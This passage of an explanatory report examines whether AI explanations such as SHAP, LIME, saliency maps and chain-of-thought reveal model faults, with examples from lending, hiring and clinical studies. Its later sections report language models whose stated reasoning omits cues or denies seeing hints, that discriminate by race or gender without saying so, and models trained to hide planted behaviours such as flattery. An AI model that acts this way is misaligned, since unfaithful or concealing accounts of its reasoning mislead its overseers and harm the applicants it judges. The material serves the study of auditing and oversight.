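Lundberg and Lee showed that the Shapley formula is the only one that meets three conditions. The attributions must add up to the output, missing inputs must get nothing, and an input's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much to every combination of the other inputs. This result determines how to divide the total once someone has chosen v, but not which v to choose or what anyone may conclude from the attributions.

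For a linear model whose inputs are treated as independent, the formula simplifies to φ_j = w_j × (x_j − average of x_j), where w_j is the weight on input j. Readers can use this to check all the examples below by hand.

### A proxy for a protected characteristic

Suppose a bank computes

score = 0.6 × income + 0.4 × postcode status,

with income on a scale from 0 to 1 and postcode status either 1 (good) or 0. The applicants belong to two equally large groups that differ in a protected characteristic, an attribute such as ethnic origin on which the law forbids discrimination. Incomes are the same in both groups, but 90% of one group and only 30% of the other have a good postcode. Postcode status is then a proxy, an input that carries information about the protected characteristic without naming it. The groups' mean scores differ by 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.24.

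Overall, 60% of applicants have a good postcode. SHAP therefore correctly gives postcode status +0.16 for those who have one and −0.24 for those who don't. The protected characteristic is not an input, so it gets no attribution. Suppose instead that 60% of *each* group has a good postcode. The overall average is still 0.6, so an applicant with a given income and postcode gets the same attributions as before, but the gap between the groups is now zero. Neither the applicant nor a regulator can tell from her explanation which situation she is in.

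An auditor who knows everyone's group can learn more by comparing average attributions between groups. The average attribution to postcode status is +0.12 in the first group and −0.12 in the second, while the average for income is the same in both. Because each person's attributions add up to their score minus a constant, the differences between the groups' average attributions always add up to the gap in mean scores. The auditor learns that the whole gap comes through the postcode, which is useful for fixing the model or arguing about whether the gap is justified. However, the auditor could already calculate the size of the gap from the scores alone. Whether the gap is unlawful is a further question, and several competing measures of group fairness are relevant to it.

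One version of SHAP reacts to the proxy. Lundberg and Lee originally defined v with a conditional average, in which the inputs that are not fixed vary only as they do among people who share the fixed values. They then assumed independence to make the calculation feasible. Suppose the bank lists the protected characteristic as an extra input that the model ignores, and income is unrelated to both postcode and group. With the conditional average, every member of the disadvantaged group gets −0.06 for the characteristic. That hints at the problem, but a non-zero attribution no longer shows that the model uses the input. It does show this in the version that assumes independence, but that version does not reveal the proxy.

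### An input that only removes noise

The opposite error is also possible. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) starts from a target z that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input is z + d, where d is a disturbance unrelated to z. The second input is d alone, which predicts z no better than chance. The best model subtracts the second input from the first and recovers z perfectly.

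Suppose both inputs average zero, and in one case z = 1 and d = 3, so the inputs are 4 and 3. SHAP gives them +4 and −3. The second input only cancels an error in the first, and statisticians call such an input a suppressor. But someone who reads the SHAP values as a list of reasons will think that the second input counted heavily against a good result.

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more general case, in which the disturbances in the two inputs are only partly correlated. LIME, both versions of SHAP, the model's gradient (how steeply the output rises with each input) and counterfactual explanations (the smallest change that flips the decision) all give the suppressor some importance. Its weight can be more than twice that of the informative input, so looking only at the top-ranked inputs doesn't reliably exclude it. A few measures correctly give it zero because they use the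 correlations in the data. One is the covariance between each input and the model's output, which is zero for d.

Neither a large attribution to a protected attribute nor a missing one proves whether outcomes are equal across groups. Suppose banks used to record joint accounts in the husband's name, so that credit files overstate men's experience by one unit and understate women's by one unit, while true reliability is distributed equally. A model that receives sex as an input can correct this error. SHAP then gives sex −1 for every man and +1 for every woman, although their mean scores are identical. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point more generally: high importance on a protected attribute may mean only that the model is removing its influence from other inputs. The attribution does correctly show that the model uses sex, which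 equality law might well forbid even for this purpose.

It is unclear how often this matters. Real suppressors are rarely fully independent of the target, and the formulas cover only a linear model with two inputs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same behaviour in simulations with a wide range of methods, but states that the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields. Haufe and colleagues think suppressors are common, and give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model will use age to adjust the blood pressure reading.

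### Two methods, two rankings

Suppose an applicant in the postcode model has a bad postcode and an income of 0.55, where the average is 0.5. The gradient ranks income first because its weight is 0.6, while the weight of postcode status is 0.4. LIME would give roughly the same result if it sampled small numerical changes to both inputs. SHAP gives income 0.6 × 0.05 = +0.03 and postcode status −0.24, so it ranks the postcode first.

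Both the gradient and SHAP are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures how much the score changes per unit of input, and SHAP measures how far each value moves this applicant's score from the average. The gradient also depends on the units. If the bank measured income on a scale from 0 to 100, the weight on income would be 0.006 and the gradient would also rank the postcode first, although every score would stay the same.

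SHAP also depends on such choices. In the Regulation B example, the main reason for a refusal depended on the comparison group, which corresponds to the reference group chosen for SHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and recommends publishing every attribution with its reference and value function. Conflicting explanations are common in practice. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants reported encountering them in their daily work.

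Publishing the assumptions doesn't help when two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as years as a customer and age of the oldest account. Retraining the model on a slightly different sample may shift its reliance from one input to the other without making its predictions any worse. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves in four lines that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning that it always ranks one input above the other. A faithful ranking must put the first input on top for one model and the second on top for another, but a stable ranking can't change between them. Rudin's case for interpretable models also relies on there being many equally good models. When the bank retrains its model, the main reason on the applicant's notice could change even if nothing about her or her score has changed.

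### The impossibility theorems

A refused applicant usually wants to know what would happen if she changed something. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether attributions can answer that. Their theorems cover every method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the output minus its average over a reference population.
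- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

The first assumption is that the input can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's, and that the reference population includes people outside the range she is asking about. The second is that, for any behaviour inside that range, the class of possible models includes some that behave that way there and follow a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not.

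Under these assumptions, take any two behaviours near the applicant, say a score that rises with income and one that falls. Any rule that tries to tell them apart from the attribution alone obeys

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the model has the first behaviour. Both are worst-case probabilities over all models in the class. Deciding by coin flip achieves equality, so no rule based on attributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

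A model whose only input is income shows why. SHAP's attribution to income is the applicant's score minus the average score. Suppose the reference population has five people, with incomes of 10, 40, 50, 60 and 90 thousand, and the applicant earns 50 thousand.

| Model | Score at 10 | at 40 | at 50 | at 60 | at 90 | Average | Attribution at 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
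| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Models A and B give income the same positive attribution, but earning slightly more helps the applicant under A and hurts her under B. Models A and C treat people near the applicant identically, but their attributions have opposite signs. If the two outer scores were 0.5, the attribution would be zero even though income still mattered. These problems arise because completeness requires the attribution to add up to a difference from the average, which depends on people whose circumstances are nothing like the applicant's. Changing the model only for people far from the applicant can therefore give the attribution any value.

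Bilodeau and colleagues also studied models that were not designed to make SHAP fail. For a simple family of curves, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, they prove that in one setting the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them on credit approval, and varied single inputs by up to 10% of their range to measure how the output responded. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some datasets, but nobody could have known in advance which ones. The networks were small, so this is moderate evidence about lending models in general, but it weakens the objection that worst cases prove little about the models banks build.

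Many credit models are built from decision trees, whose scores change in steps, so the theorems don't strictly apply to them. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) covers this case with a different criterion, under which an explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the output alone leaves open. SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions in general. All of them become informative once the recipient knows that the tree is shallow or that the function changes slowly. The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations. So even if the explanations for many refusals point to credit history, they prove nothing about the next applicant unless the recipient knows something about the model's complexity.

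Bilodeau and colleagues propose measuring the model's behaviour instead of inferring it, by running the model many times on altered inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5% ever moves the output by 1%. By their formula, n random queries detect such a change with probability 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five queries give about 92%. For ten inputs changing together, a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A bank can easily run that many queries on a credit scorer, but doing so tests the model rather than explaining it.

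### What would make an attribution correct

Haufe and colleagues trace the confusion to researchers writing an algorithm first and defining a correct explanation later, if ever. LIME's inventors never defined which inputs a correct explanation should highlight, so LIME's output is its own definition of importance and cannot be wrong. Haufe and colleagues want developers to start with what a particular user needs to know, turn this into a formal problem, and design a method for it. They want developers then to prove what the method does and test it on artificial data with known answers before trying to make explanations more stable or more pleasing to users.

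Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum condition: any input given non-zero importance must be statistically associated with the target. SHAP and LIME fail this condition because they can assign importance to suppressors. The condition suits a doctor who hopes to learn about a disease from a model, but it is a poor fit for a regulator who asks whether a model uses sex. In the joint-account example, sex fails the condition because it is not associated with reliability, even though the formula contains it. It is also unclear what "uses" means in this example. Editing only the sex column changes the score, but if the applicant had really been of the other sex, her credit file would have been different too and her score would have stayed the same. Haufe and colleagues expect different purposes to need different definitions of correctness, which seems right. Article 86 requires an explanation of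 the main elements of the decision, a phrase that could cover several of these definitions.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose a test for explanations that does not require a known right answer. They count an explanation as robust only if several methods with the same goal agree on it, just as scientists trust a result more when instruments with different weaknesses all produce it. The methods must also give different explanations for clearly different cases, since otherwise their agreement may be uninformative. Each method must first be shown to explain similar cases alike and different cases differently.

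Checking whether explanation methods agree is a reasonable filter, since a bank whose methods contradict each other on the same question should not send either answer to a customer. But agreement is weak evidence of correctness, because the methods share limitations. LIME, SHAP and gradients all give weight to the suppressor, and all of them ignore a protected characteristic that the model never receives. Developers can also train a model so that the methods agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a training method with an adjustable setting for the amount of disagreement. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't ensure correctness, and they leave it to future experiments to determine how well the two correlate.

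Expert ratings are even less of a substitute. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* gives SHAP five out of five, and LIME two, both for citing only inputs that influence the output and for leaving out only irrelevant ones. The income example contradicts SHAP's second score, because it shows that SHAP can give zero to an input that matters. The scores are based on a reading of the literature and are meant only for comparing methods, but a compliance officer could easily miss that.

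### Questions that attributions do answer

Given a stated reference population, SHAP provides an exact answer to how the difference between a score and the average should be divided among the inputs. The gradient correctly gives the effect of a very small change in an input. In the version of SHAP that treats inputs as independent, a non-zero value proves that the model depends on that input, but a value of zero does not prove that the model ignores it.

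Attributions can also point to faults that nobody thought to test for. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The held-back posts had the same pattern, so accuracy on them could not reveal the problem. Someone who suspected the problem could confirm it or rule it out by removing the headers and measuring accuracy again. Experiments with deliberately planted faults can test whether explanations find faults reliably.

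The positive informativeness results suggest a way to make explanations safer to give to customers. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) add a statement of where an explanation holds. Their example is an applicant whom a decision tree refuses for lack of savings. According to the card, saving 100 Deutschmarks or more would change the result, and her housing makes no difference. The card also includes a warning that the advice fails if she opens a checking account and may fail if she changes jobs. The provider has to work all this out from the model before issuing the card. The guarantee comes from that analysis, and the explanation alone would not support it.

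Using an interpretable model removes much of the difficulty, but not all of it. Bilodeau and colleagues' assumption about rich models does not hold for a linear model, and all the attribution methods they study recover its behaviour exactly. With Chen and colleagues' points-based credit model, an applicant can look up how any change would affect her score, so she needs no attribution. But the postcode model and the suppressor model are also linear, with only two weights each, and are about as interpretable as a model can be. A person can read the weight of 0.4 on postcode status and still not know that it lowers one group's scores by 0.24 on average, because that average depends on where people live.

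## Tests of explanations on models with known faults

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real model's output, so it is hard to tell a good explanation from one that only looks good. Researchers therefore test explanation methods on models with a fault they created themselves. For example, they might train a model to rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, then check whether the explanations highlight the tag. They also need a model without the fault for comparison, because a method that highlights the tag in both models can't show which one relies on it. Finally, they have to confirm that the faulty model does rely on the tag, usually by adding it to images that lack it and checking whether the predictions change.

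### Saliency maps from randomised networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an explanation of it should look quite different from an explanation of a trained one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether this holds for saliency maps, images that mark the pixels with the most influence on a network's output. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps at each stage. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

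Gradient maps changed a great deal in both tests, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that finds outlines without a model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had become random, but the positive and negative attributions no longer matched the original ones. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken such a map for a real explanation.

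A method whose maps don't depend on the model can't help anyone find the model's faults. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test result depends partly on the task. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object for the trained network and produced a clearly different map for a random network. The 2018 failure is therefore a reason to check guided backpropagation on the task at hand, not to reject it everywhere. A method that passes the test can still be wrong about the model, even though its maps depend on it.

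### Faults that the tester does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted more specific faults. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, with a signal added to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to the signal's class, and as healthy if it assigned fewer than 10% to that class.

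They then compared saliency maps using a standard measure of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and more than 0.75 high. The table gives their results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
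|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Healthy network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and healthy networks, both on clean images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A tester who suspects the tag and looks at tagged images will see it highlighted in the faulty network's maps. But the maps also give the tag considerable weight when a network ignores it, so the tester may reject a network without the fault. No method worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

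A tester who doesn't suspect the tag will probably look at ordinary images, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the fault in those. Their figures are a little more favourable, because for three of the four methods the two networks' maps were only weakly similar, so the fault did change them. But the tester normally has no fault-free network for comparison, and a map of an image without the tag cannot highlight the tag. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows the same limit with GradCAM and a planted patch. What the network had learned from the patch made it misclassify an image that contained no patch, so finding the cause required examining the training data.

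Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether explanations contain information about a model's faults even if people can't see it. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 healthy networks on images of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 140 of these networks and tested whether it could tell which of the other 60 were faulty from their explanations. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with saliency maps, depending on the signal, and 80% to 89% of the time with lists of the training images that most influenced an output.

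So the explanations contain evidence of the fault. However, the classifier had learned from dozens of networks with exactly the fault it was meant to detect, and an auditor who could build those networks would already know what was wrong. Methods that measure a network's reliance on a concept similarly require the tester to name the concept first. Adebayo and colleagues showed model outputs to 200 people, and no explanation method led those who had not been warned to conclusively reject the faulty networks.

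Real faults also vary in severity. *Hide and Seek* (2026) therefore adds a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images, in steps of ten percentage points, and trains a classifier at each step. The difference in accuracy between clean images and images with the block measures how much the classifier relies on the block, and a good explanation method's attributions should follow that measure. This tests methods more fairly on the moderate dependence that an auditor of a hiring or credit model is likely to find.

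### Using attributions to look for bias

Explanations are more useful when the auditor knows which inputs to watch. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of attribution methods on models that detect hate speech. They replaced the words for one group in a comment with words for another, such as "Muslim" with "Christian", and measured how much the predicted probability changed. They then checked whether predictions with a large change also had large attributions on those words.

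The best methods, several of them based on gradients, found many biased predictions. For one language model, the researchers took 4,000 predictions and flagged the half with the largest attributions on words about race. Swapping those words changed the predicted probability by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.1 in the other half. The relationship was weaker within a single group and predicted label, where the correlation between the flag and the size of the change was 0.19.

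Attributions were less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. No attribution method consistently matched simply swapping the words in a validation set and measuring the changes, which also often takes less computation. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports a worse result for software that screens job applicants, where the size of an attribution did not identify the decisions that bias had changed. Its method alters the inputs that serve as proxies and observes the effect on the decision. Wang and colleagues also cite research showing that developers can arrange explanations to hide a discriminatory rule, so a regulator shouldn't accept a provider's explanation as proof of fairness just because it shows no discrimination.

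### Stated reasoning in language models

Developers often have a language model write out its reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning reads like a record of how the model decided. Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether that record is accurate by adding cues that pointed to a particular answer, such as worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that the cues in this study significantly shifted the answers, but the stated reasoning did not mention them. It adds that newer models, trained specifically to reason at length, have sometimes denied seeing a hint that demonstrably changed their answer.

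Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an incomplete explanation is not necessarily false. They repeated the test on three small models with cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A." When a cue changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention the cue at least 80% of the time. But in many settings, replacing that reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer without mentioning the cue.

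Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor's hint, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but the other two stayed below 50%. With less conspicuous cues, such as an answer in the question's metadata, more attempts hardly helped. They conclude that much of the reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is a fair point about how models work, and it could help a developer who can sample many answers. It helps a rejected job applicant less, because the applicant gets only one explanation and needs it to include the missing cause.

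### A paired test of hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied this question to discrimination. They had language models decide, from real résumés, whether to interview candidates for jobs in information technology. They used paired tests, which change only a protected characteristic, or a sign of it, and compare the outputs. They gave the models each résumé with different names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white candidate and a woman or a man.

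Suppose 1,000 résumés go in twice, 60 of them get an interview only with name A, and 20 only with name B. The gap in interview rates is (60 − 20) / 1,000 = 4 percentage points. The 920 résumés with the same result under both names say nothing about the direction of bias. To see whether the other 80 could have split so unevenly by chance, Karvonen and Marks use McNemar's test, which in its simplest form calculates

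(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20.

Without any bias, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, so 20 is strong evidence.

Karvonen and Marks gave all the models written instructions not to discriminate, in four versions, and averaged the results. With short, simple prompts, the gaps were close to zero, as earlier studies had found. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the employer's name, the location and a description of the company culture from Meta's careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. In three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reached 6 to 9 points. The gap in the commercial models disappeared when they had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

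Across the experiments, the gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. They always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. Equality law generally protects white and male applicants too, so the direction of the gaps doesn't make them harmless.

The models' stated reasoning gave no sign of this bias. In conditions where the commercial models showed a significant gap, Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also tested the reasoning version of Claude 4 Sonnet, which recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often in one scenario. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns changed the decision, but the reasoning never acknowledged their effect. One of these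 résumés described a long career in military IT. The model recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" and wrote that the skills would transfer to a private company, but it cited the same background as a reason to reject "Todd Baker".

A recruiter who saw only one of the two texts would have found it sensible. The paired test also shows whether this candidate would have got an interview under another name, which refusal rates cannot show. A single changed decision may be due to chance if the model's answers vary between runs, so the evidence of bias comes from the uneven split over many pairs.

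Paired tests can miss discrimination through proxies. The bank in the earlier example refuses more women because their credit histories are shorter. Changing only the recorded sex leaves the credit history as it was, so the model passes the paired test and the gap in refusals remains. Karvonen and Marks partly address such proxies by removing names and adding membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those from Georgetown and Emory. College can indicate other things, such as prestige, but a correction aimed at race also reduced the gap between these candidates.

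### A repair inside the model

A language model represents a text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. In a separate set of artificial examples, Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for the two races and for the two genders. The difference between two averages gives a direction along which the model encodes race or gender. While the model processes a résumé, the correction replaces the component of its activations along that direction with a neutral value. In simplified form, this is

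v′ = v − (v·u − b) u,

where v is the activation, u is the direction with length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the groups average 1 and 3 along the direction, every activation gets the value 2, whichever name is on the résumé. The rest of the activation stays the same.

The correction reduced the gaps in the four open models to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than half a point in two models but by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B. That model's average interview rate in the realistic setting rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but raising one group's rate to the other's increases the overall average by at most half the gap, or about 6 points for a gap of 12. The correction seems to have made this model more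 lenient in general, and an employer would have to validate it again.

Both sides of the dispute over explanation and verification can cite this result. The paired test found a fault that reading the model's reasons would have missed, and it later confirmed the repair. But testing alone did not fix the fault. Written instructions had failed, and the method that worked depended on knowledge of how the model represents race and gender, which has little in common with an explanation that a candidate could read.

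It also requires access to the model's internals, so the correction covered only open models. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on recruitment software that uses another company's language model. The AI Act makes the software's provider responsible for compliance, but the provider may struggle to get the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance. If the model is closed, the provider could run the paired test and find an 11-point gap but have no way to apply the correction.

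### Biases that nobody thought to test

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test for race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this choice. One language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes attributes that might affect decisions. Another model writes versions of each application with and without the attribute, and the system compares the decisions using McNemar's test, with a stricter significance threshold because it tests many attributes. The system reports a bias as unmentioned if the stated reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

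Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They found biases towards women that the models did not mention, in five models for hiring and five for lending, mostly of 2 to 5 percentage points. They also found effects that ordinary demographic tests would have missed. For example, Gemma 3 27B's loan approval rate was 4.8 percentage points higher when the application suggested good English and 4.4 points higher when its tone was formal. Either effect could disadvantage immigrants, but deciding whether it is unlawful discrimination requires more evidence.

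In another lending test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others. For two versions of an application with identical finances, the model wrote that the applicant's debt was an insurmountable concern in one and was outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. A lender that passed on either explanation would probably not meet the EU Court of Justice's requirement to give the principles actually applied.

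Arcuschin and colleagues tested the system by instructing a model to show certain biases. The system found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to keep out of its reasoning, and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated openly. However, it can test only for biases that a language model proposes, and the rewritten applications may differ in more than the intended attribute. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race and gender far more often than the other models did, but in many cases they still affected its decisions.

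Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared ways of finding a wider range of planted faults. They trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied inputs and collected the responses. Tools that examine the model's internals helped with some models that were easier to audit but did worse overall than the best tools that used only inputs and outputs.

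Some planted faults may be weaker than labelled. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with Qwen3-14B, the original model without the planted behaviours. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of the relevant tests and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. The success rates above come from versions built on a larger model, all of which had shown their planted behaviour more often than that model did. Even so, an investigator may miss a fault because the fault is weak.

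### Scores for the AI Act's explanation duties

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* ranks explanation methods by how well they might support compliance. It scores them against the requirements for technical documentation in Article 11, the information and oversight duties in Articles 13 and 14, and the right to an explanation in Article 86. SHAP ranks first in all three, with overall scores of 0.76, 0.84 and 0.80 out of 1.

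The scores combine ratings based on the literature, not on tests. ChatGPT proposed a first version of the ratings, and the researchers then revised every one. They also varied the weight of each legal requirement by up to 20%, which left the rankings unchanged, but this didn't test the ratings themselves. For Article 86, SHAP gets

(1.0 for faithfulness + 0.8 for robustness + 0.6 for simplicity) / 3 = 0.80.

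SHAP's 1.0 comes from two perfect ratings, and the earlier income example contradicts one of them. If both ratings were 3 out of 5, SHAP's total would fall to 0.67, just behind Anchors, a method that explains outputs with short if-then rules. The assessment states that its scores are not proof of compliance. Planted-fault tests could replace some of the ratings with measurements, but a provider would have to run the tests on models and data like its own.

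## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors and bias

Even an explanation that contains clear evidence of a fault does not help if the person reading it approves the output anyway. The human oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems relies on people noticing such faults. Researchers test whether explanations help them do so by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong, showing explanations to only some of them, and comparing the two groups' decisions.

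### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's advice. A loan officer shows it when she approves a refusal she would have questioned from a colleague, or misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Reliance is what people do, whereas trust is an attitude, so an officer can distrust a system and still follow it because she has no time to check.

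Accuracy alone doesn't show whether reliance is appropriate. Suppose an officer reviews 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No explanation | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Informative explanation | 64 | 10 | 74 |

The persuasive explanation makes her accept 90% of all advice instead of 70%. Her accuracy rises by 12 points because the model is usually right, but she catches two errors instead of six. With the informative explanation, she reaches the same accuracy and catches ten errors. If researchers report only accuracy, readers can't see the difference between the two explanations.

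### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment with professionals. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three diseases was to be a cause. Each clinician assessed two cases alone and then six with a model's advice. The advice came from a standard model in three of the six cases and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw image explanations of the advice.

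Without advice, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed.

| Advice | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment was too small to show whether they made things slightly worse or recovered more than half of the loss. Clinicians who saw the explanations still did clearly worse than they had with no AI.

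The explanations did show that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This may not have helped because, as Cinà and colleagues note, a highlighted patch doesn't show which feature in it the model used. For example, a clinician who sees a mark over a rib may not think of bone density.

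Other medical results are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a saliency map, but the last gain was not statistically significant. The review also describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated GradCAM saliency maps highly for clarity and trust, but these ratings don't show whether the maps would have improved their decisions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another 2026 review, counts 13 studies that measured performance with and without explanations. Performance improved in five, stayed about the same in six and got worse in two. These counts ignore the size of each study and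 of its effect, but they suggest that a hospital can't assume explanations will help.

### Seeing the whole formula

A saliency map may be unclear or misrepresent the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided both problems by showing people the exact formula of a linear model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 paid online participants in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the model's help. The model used either two or eight inputs. Everyone who had a model received the same predictions, but only some also saw the formula.

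In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They didn't follow its predictions more closely than others did on ordinary apartments, although on average people would have done better by adopting the model's price.

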